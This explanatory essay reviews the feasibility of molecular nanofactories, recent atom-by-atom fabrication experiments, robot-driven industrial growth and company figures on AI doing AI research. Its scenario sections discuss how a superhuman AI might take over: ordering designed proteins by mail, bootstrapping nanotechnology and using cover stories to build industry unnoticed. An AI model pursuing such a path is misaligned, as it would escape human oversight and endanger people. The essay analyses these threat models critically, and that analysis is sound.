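Phoenix assumed that a single working fabricator already existed and calculated that engineers could get from it to a full-sized factory by building about sixty devices, each roughly twice as large as the last. Building them would take about 40 days if every design worked on the first attempt. The calculation suggests that a nanofactory could follow quickly after a fabricator, but it doesn't help estimate when anyone will build a fabricator.

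### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

The best-known numbers in the subject come from *Engines of Creation*. In the passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler imagines a replicator made of a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes. Ten hours contain 36 such periods. If every machine keeps copying, the number after ten hours is

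2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

If the machines are mostly carbon, all 69 billion together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Another thirty doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring the total to more than a tonne. The arithmetic is correct, but the later doublings depend on several assumptions that hardly matter at the milligram scale.

One assumption is that the replicators get their feedstock from what *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls a special chemical bath, not from dirt or air. They stop replicating when the bath runs out. For a tonne of replicators to double in the next 17 minutes, ordinary chemical plants would have to supply at least another tonne of prepared chemicals in that time.

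Energy and heat are another problem. Phoenix allowed 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each atom placed, or about 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, enough to boil away some 190 kilograms of water. At that rate, the 69 billion replicators in the bottle would give off less than a watt. A tonne of them, still doubling every 1,000 seconds, would give off about 500 megawatts, as much as a power station produces. Without an elaborate cooling system, they would overheat long before reaching that mass.

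Growth also depends sharply on accuracy, because the copies have to work. Suppose that one misplaced atom ruins a copy. With one error per billion placements, about 37% of the copies are perfect, and ten hours of replication yields around 80,000 working machines instead of 69 billion. With one error per hundred million, the original would probably not have made a perfect copy by then. Real designs could tolerate some errors.

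The same limits apply on a larger scale to Phoenix's factory. It gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat at full speed, so he included a coolant of suspended ice particles, flowing at just under two liters a second. If each factory copies itself in twelve hours, 24 doublings would produce 17 million factories in twelve days, and together they would use about as much electricity as the world now generates. Phoenix expected factories to build their own solar collectors, which he thought would generate as much energy within a few days as was used to make them. If he is right, the doubling time would lengthen from hours to days once the factories had used up the existing electricity supply, which would still be far faster growth than any industry has achieved.

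In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued that free-standing replicators were unnecessary. A free-standing replicator has to carry its own chemical tools, controls and casing. In a factory, specialized machines divide up the work and get their power, cooling and instructions from outside. The factory can still make another factory, so production can still grow exponentially. It is also safer, because none of its parts can do anything once the power or feedstock is cut off. Drexler had helped to popularize the fear of "gray goo", runaway replicators that consume the living world, but he and Phoenix now argued that nobody would create them by accident.

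Giving up free-floating replicators matters less to the hard takeoff argument than it might seem, because it doesn't slow the doublings. But it does make replication depend on power lines and chemical supplies, which people can see and interrupt.

### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. Foresight Institute quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". A chemical reaction involves both the atom being moved and its neighbors, so Smalley thought a machine would need to control a dozen or so atoms at once. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, and they would not all fit in a space about a nanometer wide. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He called the other problem sticky fingers,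 because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed any fingers. In letters reprinted in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, he pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in living cells, position reactive molecules without fingers. The arm he proposed would hold one molecule by a chemical bond. It would not need to hold the neighboring atoms, because ordinary chemistry would determine how they responded to the approaching molecule.

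This is a good reply to the fat fingers argument. Smalley responded in December 2003 that if the tools were like enzymes, they would need water and could make only the kinds of material that living things make. If they were not like enzymes, pushing two molecules together would seldom cause the reaction the designer wanted. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley agreed that assemblers could use something like enzymes. He did, but he still denied that dry machines could build hard materials such as diamond, which is what Drexler wanted assemblers to do.

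The New Atlantis concluded in 2004 that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's nanotechnology. That was fair to Drexler, since Smalley had asserted without calculations that controlled reactions would fail. But Drexler couldn't point to a machine that performed them, and Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, that atoms would stick to the manipulator moving them, was a question for experiments.

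### Jones on heat, stickiness and shape

Richard Jones, the physicist who criticized the singularitarian "belief-package", argued in more detail in *Soft Machines* (2004) and later essays that engineers who shrink gears and arms to the size of molecules will face unfamiliar physical conditions.

In that world everything shakes. Heat makes an arm wobble around its intended position by a typical distance

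σ = √(k_B T / s)

where T is the absolute temperature, s is the stiffness of the arm and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter wobbles by about 0.02 nanometers. An arm a hundred times softer wobbles by 0.2 nanometers, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, so it would often hit the wrong atom.

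Drexler's answer was to make the arms stiff, which is one reason he wanted to build with diamond. The chance that the tip is a distance d off target is proportional to exp(−sd²/2k_B T), where s is the arm's stiffness. For an error of 0.1 nanometers, doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per meter reduces this factor from about one in 175,000 to about one in 30 billion. But the tip has to be a small molecule, which bends even if the rest of the arm is stiff.

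Jones also argued that surfaces stick together at this scale, and a figure from Phoenix supports him. Two flat surfaces touching over 100 square nanometers hold together as strongly as a solid diamond rod with a cross-section of one square nanometer. Phoenix treated this adhesion as an advantage, because the factory's larger machines could use it to grip blocks. But it is a problem for sliding parts, and it makes a stray molecule in the mechanism much more dangerous than a speck of dust in a clock.

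Jones's objection about unstable surfaces is harder to answer with a calculation about stiffness. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbors to bond with than atoms inside, so they often rearrange themselves, and a small diamond gear may not keep the shape its designer drew. The usual reply is that capping the surface with hydrogen uses up the spare bonds. This works well for finished diamond surfaces, but an unfinished part needs uncapped atoms wherever the machine is about to add something.

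Jones thought that biology already had a better way to build at this scale. Proteins are soft and floppy, and they work in water at body temperature. Random motion brings the parts together, stickiness makes them assemble themselves, and motor proteins change shape to turn chemical energy into movement. He expected progress to come from imitating these proteins rather than shrinking machine-shop equipment.

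A nanotechnology of this kind could do remarkable things in medicine, but it would not obviously produce a desktop box that makes computers, solar panels and more boxes. Drexler's supporters often cite cells as proof that molecular machines are possible, but cells are proof only for the kind of machine Jones recommended.

### The 2006 assessment

When the US Congress passed its nanotechnology bill in 2003, it changed a planned study of Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing into one of "molecular self-assembly", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. Mark Modzelewski, the spokesman in the title, said that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

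The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the resulting review in 2006. The review discussed Drexler's ideas after all. The committee accepted that his technical arguments drew on established science, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems he proposed could carry out, how fast and efficiently they would work, or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

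Unlike Smalley, the committee did not call the proposal impossible, but it declined to accept calculations in place of experimental results. Calculations of how fast replicators would multiply depend on the quantities the committee called unpredictable, so in 2006 nobody could say whether a replicator would take 1,000 seconds or 1,000 years to copy itself.

Molecular manufacturing received little of the US program's funding, most of which went to new materials and conventional chemistry. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that the program had seemed from a distance to adopt his vision, but that "a closer look showed a different reality". A Fourmilab review of one of his later books describes him giving up the word "nanotechnology" and calling his own idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

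### Moving atoms one at a time

Experimenters were moving individual atoms before *Nanosystems* appeared. Their main tool is the scanning tunneling microscope, which brings a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. In 1990 physicists at IBM used one to push xenon atoms across nickel. Others learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off silicon with electric current, and then let gas molecules containing phosphorus settle on the bare spots. They have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom.

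None of this is quite what Drexler proposed. Xenon atoms rest on the surface without forming strong bonds, and the gas molecules arrive at random angles. A Japanese group came closer in 2003 when it removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone.

Freitas and Merkle used computers to work out which reactions a diamond-building machine would need. In a description reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas calls this a three-year project covering a comprehensive set of reactions and tips. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won a public grant to test such reactions. He was not a committed supporter of the idea, having earlier argued with Phoenix about whether the reactions were feasible. His group used the force of a microscope tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, but it never reported building anything out of diamond.

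One difficulty was that experimenters seldom knew the exact shape of their tip. Its last few atoms determine what reaction takes place, and they can change whenever the tip touches something. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started, now describes its long-term goal in the past tense, saying it "was to design, and ultimately to build" a working nanofactory.

The most important recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors. The company's researchers reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. They scatter tall, specially designed molecules over a silicon surface and use a broad, flat silicon chip as the probe. Each upright molecule then acts as a tip that images the chip above it. The molecules are identical because chemists made them, so the experimenters know what the tip is made of. The molecules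 also serve as tools for building on the flat end of the probe.

Barrera and colleagues first used this arrangement to remove single hydrogen atoms from the probe. They switched off the voltage, moved the probe a set distance toward a molecule, and pulled it back. This removed the intended atom in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026 the company's researchers reported adding atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes their tool, a cage of mostly carbon atoms on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a cap.

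1. The experimenters remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving two reactive spots.
2. They move to one side and knock the iodine cap off the molecule, which exposes the carbon pair.
3. They line the molecule up with the two spots and switch off the voltage.
4. They push the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometers, pulling back to take an image after each attempt, until the image changes.
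5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

A carbon pair ended up in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers repeated the procedure to draw an X out of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair on top of the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms. When they built two such chains side by side, the last step succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

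In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used less preparation, pressing the same molecule against bare silicon without hydrogen. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often came away with a silicon atom instead. The researchers could seldom carry out more than about five steps in a row as planned.

This is an experimental example of Smalley's sticky finger problem. A bond has to break when the tool pulls back, and the two candidates at the carbon pair had almost the same calculated strength, 5.21 and 5.18 electron volts. The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced a single germanium atom in it with carbon, which strengthened its grip. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (about −196°C), and never left its carbon behind.

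The experiments support Drexler on the point he and Smalley disputed. A dry machine with no fingers can make and break chosen bonds by position, and chemists can adjust how sticky the tool is. The experiments also show that Smalley identified a real difficulty, because each material and each kind of site may need its own tool and preparation.

The experiments also support Jones's warnings. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighboring rows, the remaining atoms rearranged themselves into a new pair. Single vacancies kept switching between shapes even at 4 kelvin. In the carbon experiments, the tool sometimes picked up an unwanted hydrogen atom from nearby, and Cowie and colleagues list the molecule's sideways flexibility as one possible cause. Compared with room temperature, thermal wobble is nearly nine times smaller at 4 kelvin and about half as large at 77 kelvin.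 The work has therefore avoided most of the shaking that worried Jones, although the success at 77 kelvin is encouraging.

All three papers are preprints by people who work or worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology, and the data behind at least one are not public. The evidence would be much stronger if another laboratory reproduced the results.

### Machines made of protein

Protein engineering, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a starting point for molecular manufacturing, has also advanced. Nobody could design a protein from scratch at the time, because nobody could predict how a chain of amino acids would fold. Machine-learning programs can now predict this for many proteins and can propose new ones with a chosen shape.

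In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published computer-designed enzymes that carry out a multistep reaction. The proteins' crystal structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometer. The method gives precise control over thousands of atoms and works in water at room temperature. Bacteria can produce such proteins by the trillion, so it is easy to scale up.

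Protein machines are still a long way from a nanofactory. An enzyme speeds up one reaction and isn't programmable. Engineers might use designed proteins to build stiffer machines, and use those to build still stiffer ones, as Drexler hoped. But nobody has yet used designed proteins to build a programmable arm that makes parts for another arm.

### The distance to a fabricator

The silicon experiments are the closest to Drexler's proposal, so they allow the most direct comparison with what Phoenix's design needs.

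| | Published results, 2025–2026 | Phoenix's fabricator |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest job** | 18 carbon atoms added, or about 10 silicon atoms removed | 1.4 billion atoms placed |
| **Failures** | 3% to 16% when adding carbon to prepared sites; none in 163 removals of silicon | fewer than 1 in 25 million |
| **Speed** | one operation at a time, with an image after each attempt | about 130,000 atoms a second |
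| **Number working together** | one | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Temperature** | 4 or 77 kelvin | near room temperature |

Phoenix based the error rate on a design by Merkle in which a sealed sheath of 25 million atoms had to be perfect. He thought the true requirement was probably closer to one in a billion. The run of 163 successes is encouraging but too short to show an error rate that low, because a tool that failed 1% of the time would produce such a run about one time in five. Experimenters would need about 75 million operations without a mistake to establish a failure rate below one in 25 million.

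Checking for errors and correcting them could close part of the gap. Blue and colleagues sometimes knocked a second silicon atom loose and were able to pick it up again. Living cells copy DNA at hundreds of letters a second and end up with about one error per billion letters, because enzymes proofread the copy and repair most mistakes. Phoenix's design doesn't check individual atoms, because sensors would make the fabricator bigger and more complicated. A machine that checked its work could use less accurate chemistry, but it would run more slowly.

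Speed looks like the worst problem. If an operation takes ten minutes and adds two atoms, one microscope would need about 13,000 years to build a single block of 1.4 billion atoms. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) reports that the microscopes' basic design has barely changed since 1982, and that they will need "dramatic re-engineering" before anyone can manufacture with them. It recommends steadier tips, faster motion and many small probes working in parallel.

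Going from 18 atoms to 1.4 billion takes about 26 doublings. If the size of the largest structure doubled every year, researchers would reach 1.4 billion atoms in the early 2050s. If it grew by 18 atoms every year, they would need almost 80 million years. There is no trend yet to show which is more likely, and even yearly doubling would only match a fabricator's size, not its speed or its ability to copy itself. Whether progress is exponential or linear matters a great deal to this part of the hard takeoff scenario, at least while human researchers do the work.

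### Possible, unproven and distant

No known law of physics forbids molecular manufacturing in general. Bacteria can build copies of themselves from simple chemicals in well under an hour, so fast self-replication and very low error rates are both possible. The Ottawa experiments showed that mechanical positioning can direct the formation of strong chemical bonds without water or enzymes. These results are evidence against Smalley's claim that the whole idea is physically impossible.

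Physics may still rule out parts of the design. Nobody has built a diamond gear a few nanometers across or measured its friction after a billion turns. Nobody has shown that a dry machine can build another like itself, or that it could do so in three hours from cheap feedstock. The calculations in *Nanosystems* and in Phoenix's paper are reasons to take these possibilities seriously. If any of them fails, a nanofactory could still be possible but much slower or more expensive than its advocates expect.

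Researchers can probably achieve much more modest goals soon, none of which requires a machine that can copy itself. They may draw larger patterns on silicon, develop tools for other elements and make experimental electronic or quantum devices with every atom in a known place. Protein designers will probably produce better enzymes and medicines.

Past forecasts of molecular manufacturing have not done well. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to overcome poverty and disease and clean up the environment. More than half the decade has passed, and it has done none of these things. Phoenix, more cautiously, said in an interview with Rawstern (2003), *All About Bootstrapping*, that a nanofactory was likely within the lifetimes of people then in their fifties. Those people are now in their seventies and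 eighties, so his forecast will come true only if progress is very rapid.

Few people worked on the problem for most of that time, so the slow progress is weaker evidence of difficulty than it would otherwise be. The recent results came after one company assembled a team of dozens and built its own microscopes, and a larger effort might go considerably faster. Even so, forty years after *Engines of Creation*, the longest sequences in the Ottawa papers run to about ten steps. The human record therefore doesn't support a forecast in which someone builds the first nanofactory without decades of experiments. Such a forecast has to assume that a superhuman engineer would need far fewer experiments than people do.

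## Scenarios that join AGI to molecular manufacturing

Singularitarians expected a superhuman AI engineer to design the first nanofactory, and they expected nanofactories to build better computers for the engineer to run on. In the full scenario, these computers would help the engineer produce better designs, which would lead to still more computers. This loop could start with either the AI or the nanofactory.

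### Which comes first

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, imagined a world with nanofactories but no AGI. In the comments he guessed that a cubic meter of molecular-scale computers and a megawatt of electricity could run enough uploads to outnumber a group of living researchers. He expected somebody to "brute-force" an AI, using enormous computing power to make up for a poor understanding of intelligence. One commenter doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Current AI does depend heavily on computing power, which favors Yudkowsky, but developers also needed huge amounts of human writing, which a nanofactory can't produce.

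Yudkowsky wrote that if uploads came before nanocomputers, the first ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. If they came afterward, the first ones might run ten thousand times faster than a person.

AI has advanced much further than molecular manufacturing, so AGI now looks likely to come first. It would run on ordinary computers and contribute to nanotechnology mainly through design work. Yudkowsky (1999) recognized the importance of this early, in a mailing-list discussion of whether nanotechnology could let a small group take over the world. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, but that a small lab could do it if AI could already do "semiautomated design" when the first assembler worked.

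His 2008 post explains why design would still be hard once manufacturing was easy. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious everywhere except on debugging, where it assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of programmers to make computers do what people want. A nanofactory's owners would have the same problem with atoms, unless an AGI did the engineering for them.

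### Proteins by post

An AGI on ordinary computers would also need some way to act on the physical world. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how it might get one quickly. In his scenario, one AI quickly reaches superhuman ability and learns to predict how proteins fold. It designs proteins that work together as a crude molecular machine, orders them from a commercial laboratory, and finds a person willing to receive the parcel. That machine helps make a better one, and further steps lead to molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week. He didn't claim that an AI would take exactly this route, and he expected it to look for another if one failed.

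Hanson objected to the size of the leap in the comments on his post "Whither Manufacturing?", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, saying that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. The scenario requires a week-old machine that has had almost no visible effect on the outside world to know how to build a small industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Yudkowsky answered that ribosomes, the parts of cells that assemble proteins, are fairly general factories and can replicate themselves. This overstates what ribosomes can do, because a ribosome makes only proteins and can't be copied without much of the other machinery of a living cell.

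Protein folding, the first obstacle in the story, has since been mostly solved, but this hasn't brought anyone close to a nanofactory. That suggests folding was one of the easier steps, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, whose engineer was superhuman. One commenter in *For FAI*, a forum discussion of whether nanotechnology is a good example for AI safety advocates to use, designed new arrangements of atoms for a living. He doubted that a lack of cleverness is all that stops people from making an assembler from a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. He compared the task to building a chosen Lego structure by shaking the bin while blindfolded.

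A scenario like Yudkowsky's can show that a path exists with no known contradiction in it, which is a useful answer to anyone who says a mind in a computer could never gain physical power. But it can't show how likely that path is. Yudkowsky warned in *Total Nano Domination* about "burdensome details", since each detail added to a story is another thing that could go wrong. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only about 11%.

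A defender can reply that a superhuman AI would have many paths to choose from, but these paths are unlikely to be independent. Twenty independent paths with a 5% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one works. If all of them need molecular machines that can be made to work with very few experiments, and there is a 10% chance that such machines are possible, then the chance that at least one path works can't exceed 10%, however many the AI considers.

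### Could one group pull ahead?

Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* explains why nanotechnology might allow a local takeover even though computers had not. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose progress it didn't control. A nanofactory that made its own computers and solar cells would "swallow" its supply chain, so every improvement would make the next one easier without outside help.

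Yudkowsky started with a simple scenario in which a hundred groups are racing to build self-replicating machines and one succeeds a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead seems like enough. Yudkowsky then withdrew most of this argument, because replicators alone don't let anyone govern the world. The winner would still have to design weapons or surveillance systems.

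He also pointed out that replication can be partial. A factory might make 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still have to buy an expensive computer chip. At 99% by value, each dollar of bought parts supports a hundred dollars' worth of new factory. But once the factories need every part that suppliers can make, their number can grow only as fast as the supply of parts. He could believe that development would be gradual and give nobody a sudden military advantage, with many countries at different points on this scale and all of them still holding nuclear weapons.

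Uploads made Yudkowsky less confident. He imagined a world where nanotechnology already exists and one country gets working uploads a day before its rivals. At ten thousand times human speed, the uploads experience about a year in an hour. They might use that year to reach a hundred thousand times human speed, then use the next hour, about ten years to them, to reach a million times. Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this world, because he expected an AI to end it first. He meant it only to illustrate that a race becomes less stable when a small improvement can immediately speed up both research and production.

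Hanson answered by posting extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), which argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency, or autarky, from the technologies they imagine. The human mind evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed, but people became rich by specializing and trading. He thought futurists ignored this when they imagined nanofactories, space colonies and an AI that outgrows the world from one laboratory.

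Hanson expected nanotechnology to make manufacturing capital cheap, but that capital accounted for only about 5% of output, a third of all spending on manufacturing. A box that makes anything from a design file would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, which required AI far beyond what existed. Hanson accepted that such a box was possible but doubted that anyone would choose it, because although isolated producers become more capable over time, so do producers who trade.

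In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably spread gradually, with human operators overseeing larger and larger systems and eventually disappearing in some cases. Hanson replied that full automation need not mean local production, because each automated plant could specialize and ship parts to the others. Yudkowsky offered the personal computer as a counterexample. Although sending data costs almost nothing, a typical computer did its own processing instead of sending hard jobs to specialized machines elsewhere. The example is weaker today, because people now send much of their hardest computing, including nearly all use of the leading AI models, to remote data centers full of specialized chips.

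Hanson had been making the same complaint for years. When another list member claimed that nanotechnology would make local production cheaper than transport, Hanson (1996) told him to defend the statement, since companies also pay to invent products, market them and retool for them. In "Whither Manufacturing?" he acknowledged that a nearby general-purpose plant saves customers time, but he saw no general reason to expect nanotechnology to favor local plants. His argument also bears on secrecy, because the more an AI depends on distant suppliers, the harder it is for the AI to build an industry unnoticed. Yudkowsky thought a socially skilled AI would invent good cover stories.

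Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", posted two days after the extracts, is about how people talk about such races. He wrote that any new technology produces winners and losers, and that anyone can describe it as a war that one side must win completely. If enough people believe this, they stop sharing and trading, and the war becomes real. He conceded that a group with the last breakthrough in brain emulation could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap. But he wanted "a damn good additional argument" before treating AI as far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology.

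Yudkowsky replied with three possibilities. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if competitors share nothing. It might be somewhat steeper, so that a leader could pull away by keeping its discoveries secret, but not if everyone shared. Or it might contain cliffs, so that one more discovery lets somebody take over even after everyone has shared. He thought that nanotechnology was probably in the second category, where Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecies are possible, and that AI was in the third, because AI depended more on rare insights and different AIs would be too unlike one another to exchange improvements. The second reason has not fitted current AI systems well, since most of the leading ones have similar designs and developers can train one model on another's output.

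The economist James Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years after the first human-level emulations, and Yudkowsky the time around an intelligence explosion. If years separate the two periods, trade could spread the benefits of the emulations widely and one group could still pull ahead later. Neither argument establishes how long the gap would be.

### Waiting for deliveries

A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked how much research time goes into thinking and how much into simulations and physical experiments, a concern much like Kelly's criticism of "thinkism". Yudkowsky's hour-by-hour schedule assumes that thinking takes nearly all of the time.

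Suppose a mind runs a thousand times faster than a person. A three-day delivery feels to it like about eight years. It can use that time to plan, but if the project needs 30 rounds of deliveries, and the mind has to see the result of each round before it can design the next, the deliveries alone take 90 days.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of problem. If w is the share of a project that can't go any faster, and everything else goes s times faster, then the whole project goes faster by a factor of

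1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a project has 30 rounds, each of which takes a human team 27 days of thought and three days of waiting. Waiting then takes up a tenth of the time (w = 0.1), so the project can't be sped up more than tenfold, however fast the thinking becomes. This limit is behind Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

| Speed of thought | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
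| Human | 810 days | 90 days | 900 days |
| 10 times human | 81 days | 90 days | 171 days |
| 1,000 times human | 19 hours | 90 days | 91 days |
| 1,000,000 times human | about a minute | 90 days | 90 days |

Going from a thousand times human speed to a million saves less than a day, but cutting the rounds from 30 to three saves 81 days. The quality of the mind therefore matters more than its speed. Vinge's "weak" superhuman, a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, would spend almost the whole project waiting. A better mind might need fewer rounds, because it could test most of its ideas in simulation and send out only the best.

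Protein folding is the best evidence for this reply. Finding one protein's shape by experiment could take months or years, and a program can now often predict it in minutes. But the program was trained on well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had spent about half a century measuring. No comparable archive exists for molecular machines that build with carbon or silicon, so somebody would have to collect the data first.

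An AI could instead calculate how atoms behave from the known laws of quantum mechanics. Exact calculations take impossibly long for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations. The computation needed for a common type of approximation grows with about the cube of the number of atoms, so a thousand times the computing power handles only ten times as many atoms. Approximations also introduce errors that can change the answer. In the Ottawa experiments on silicon, the two bonds that might break differed in calculated strength by only 0.03 electron volts, less than the 0.04 error that chemists generally regard as good accuracy. The experimenters had to try the tool to find out how often each bond broke.

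A superhuman chemist might well invent better approximations that would reduce the number of experiments, but it would still need measurements to learn where the new methods could be trusted. Nobody knows whether building the first nanofactory would then take 30 more rounds of experiments or 30,000.

The length of a round varies just as much. An AI with its own microscope might test a small change in ten minutes, so 30 rounds would take five hours. Building a new kind of microscope could take months. An AI that already controls a large automated laboratory is in a much better position than one that has to order everything by post, but even it can't run experiments in parallel when the result of one determines what to try next.

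Even bold forecasts now tend to allow for some of this delay. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, as expecting a population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or something similar "a year or two" into the process. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, but is less convinced that new physical technology would follow as Cotra expects. A year or two is much longer than a week, though it would still be extremely fast compared with the last forty years of work on molecular manufacturing.

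### Robots instead of nanofactories

Recent writers have mostly moved nanotechnology to the end of their scenarios and put robots and automated factories in its place. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, who might produce ten times as much within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines can build almost any structure.

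In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimated the speed of the robot stage, assuming no new technology and no superintelligence. He used government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. Today an extra factory is of little use without extra workers. If factories can also make robot workers, nearly all output can go into building more capacity, and growth compounds.

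Binder found that such an economy could double its output about once a year. The doubling time is still well under two years when construction time is included. It is 20 months if half the output goes to human consumption. Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 an hour of human labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

These growth rates are for an economy that is already automated, and getting there takes longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives reasons to expect a slower start. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The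 supply of high-precision gears for robot joints limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output, or about five doublings. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because many of Binder's robots are arms or self-driving excavators rather than humanoids.

Binder also considers what happens if some jobs prove hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, there would be a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is the same for a factory that makes 95% of itself.

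Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss much faster growth at the nanotechnology stage, with doublings as short as a week, and the natural resource limits that growth at that pace would soon reach. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use grew in step with output, an industry that started at today's size would need all of that sunlight after about 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if output doubled every year and three months if it doubled every week.

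Hanson's objection to autarky is weaker against this version, because the system that copies itself is a whole economy. It has hundreds of specialized industries and keeps the division of labor without human workers. Such a system also can't start unnoticed in a basement, and could plausibly be the size of a country. Yudkowsky thought the same about nanotechnology in 1999.

The value of a head start depends on the doubling time. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, which could decide a war. At that rate, the one-week lead from *Total Nano Domination* would mean only about 1.3% more production. If industry doubled every week, the same lead would mean twice the production, but only a country that had already gone through the slower stages could reach that speed.

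## Measurements of AI doing AI research, and what experts expect

All of these scenarios begin with an AI that can do AI research. In 2026 the leading companies began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI already does. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have been able to check only a few of them.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic published the most detailed count in September 2026. It said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt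 while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. One Claude model examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate one assigned the level. Globaia, a group that charts global trends, reports that these ratings were identical to the staff's own 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time.

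Being within one level is not very reassuring, because "collaborates" and "leads" are one level apart. A stricter reading of "leads" could lower the 26% a lot. The share of the work that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in the following months. Overrating is less likely to explain this rise, because a rater that overstated Claude's role in August would probably have overstated it in March too.

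The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the percentages matched shares of researchers' time and the work Claude leads took no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

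OpenAI had published its own figures eleven days earlier, in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

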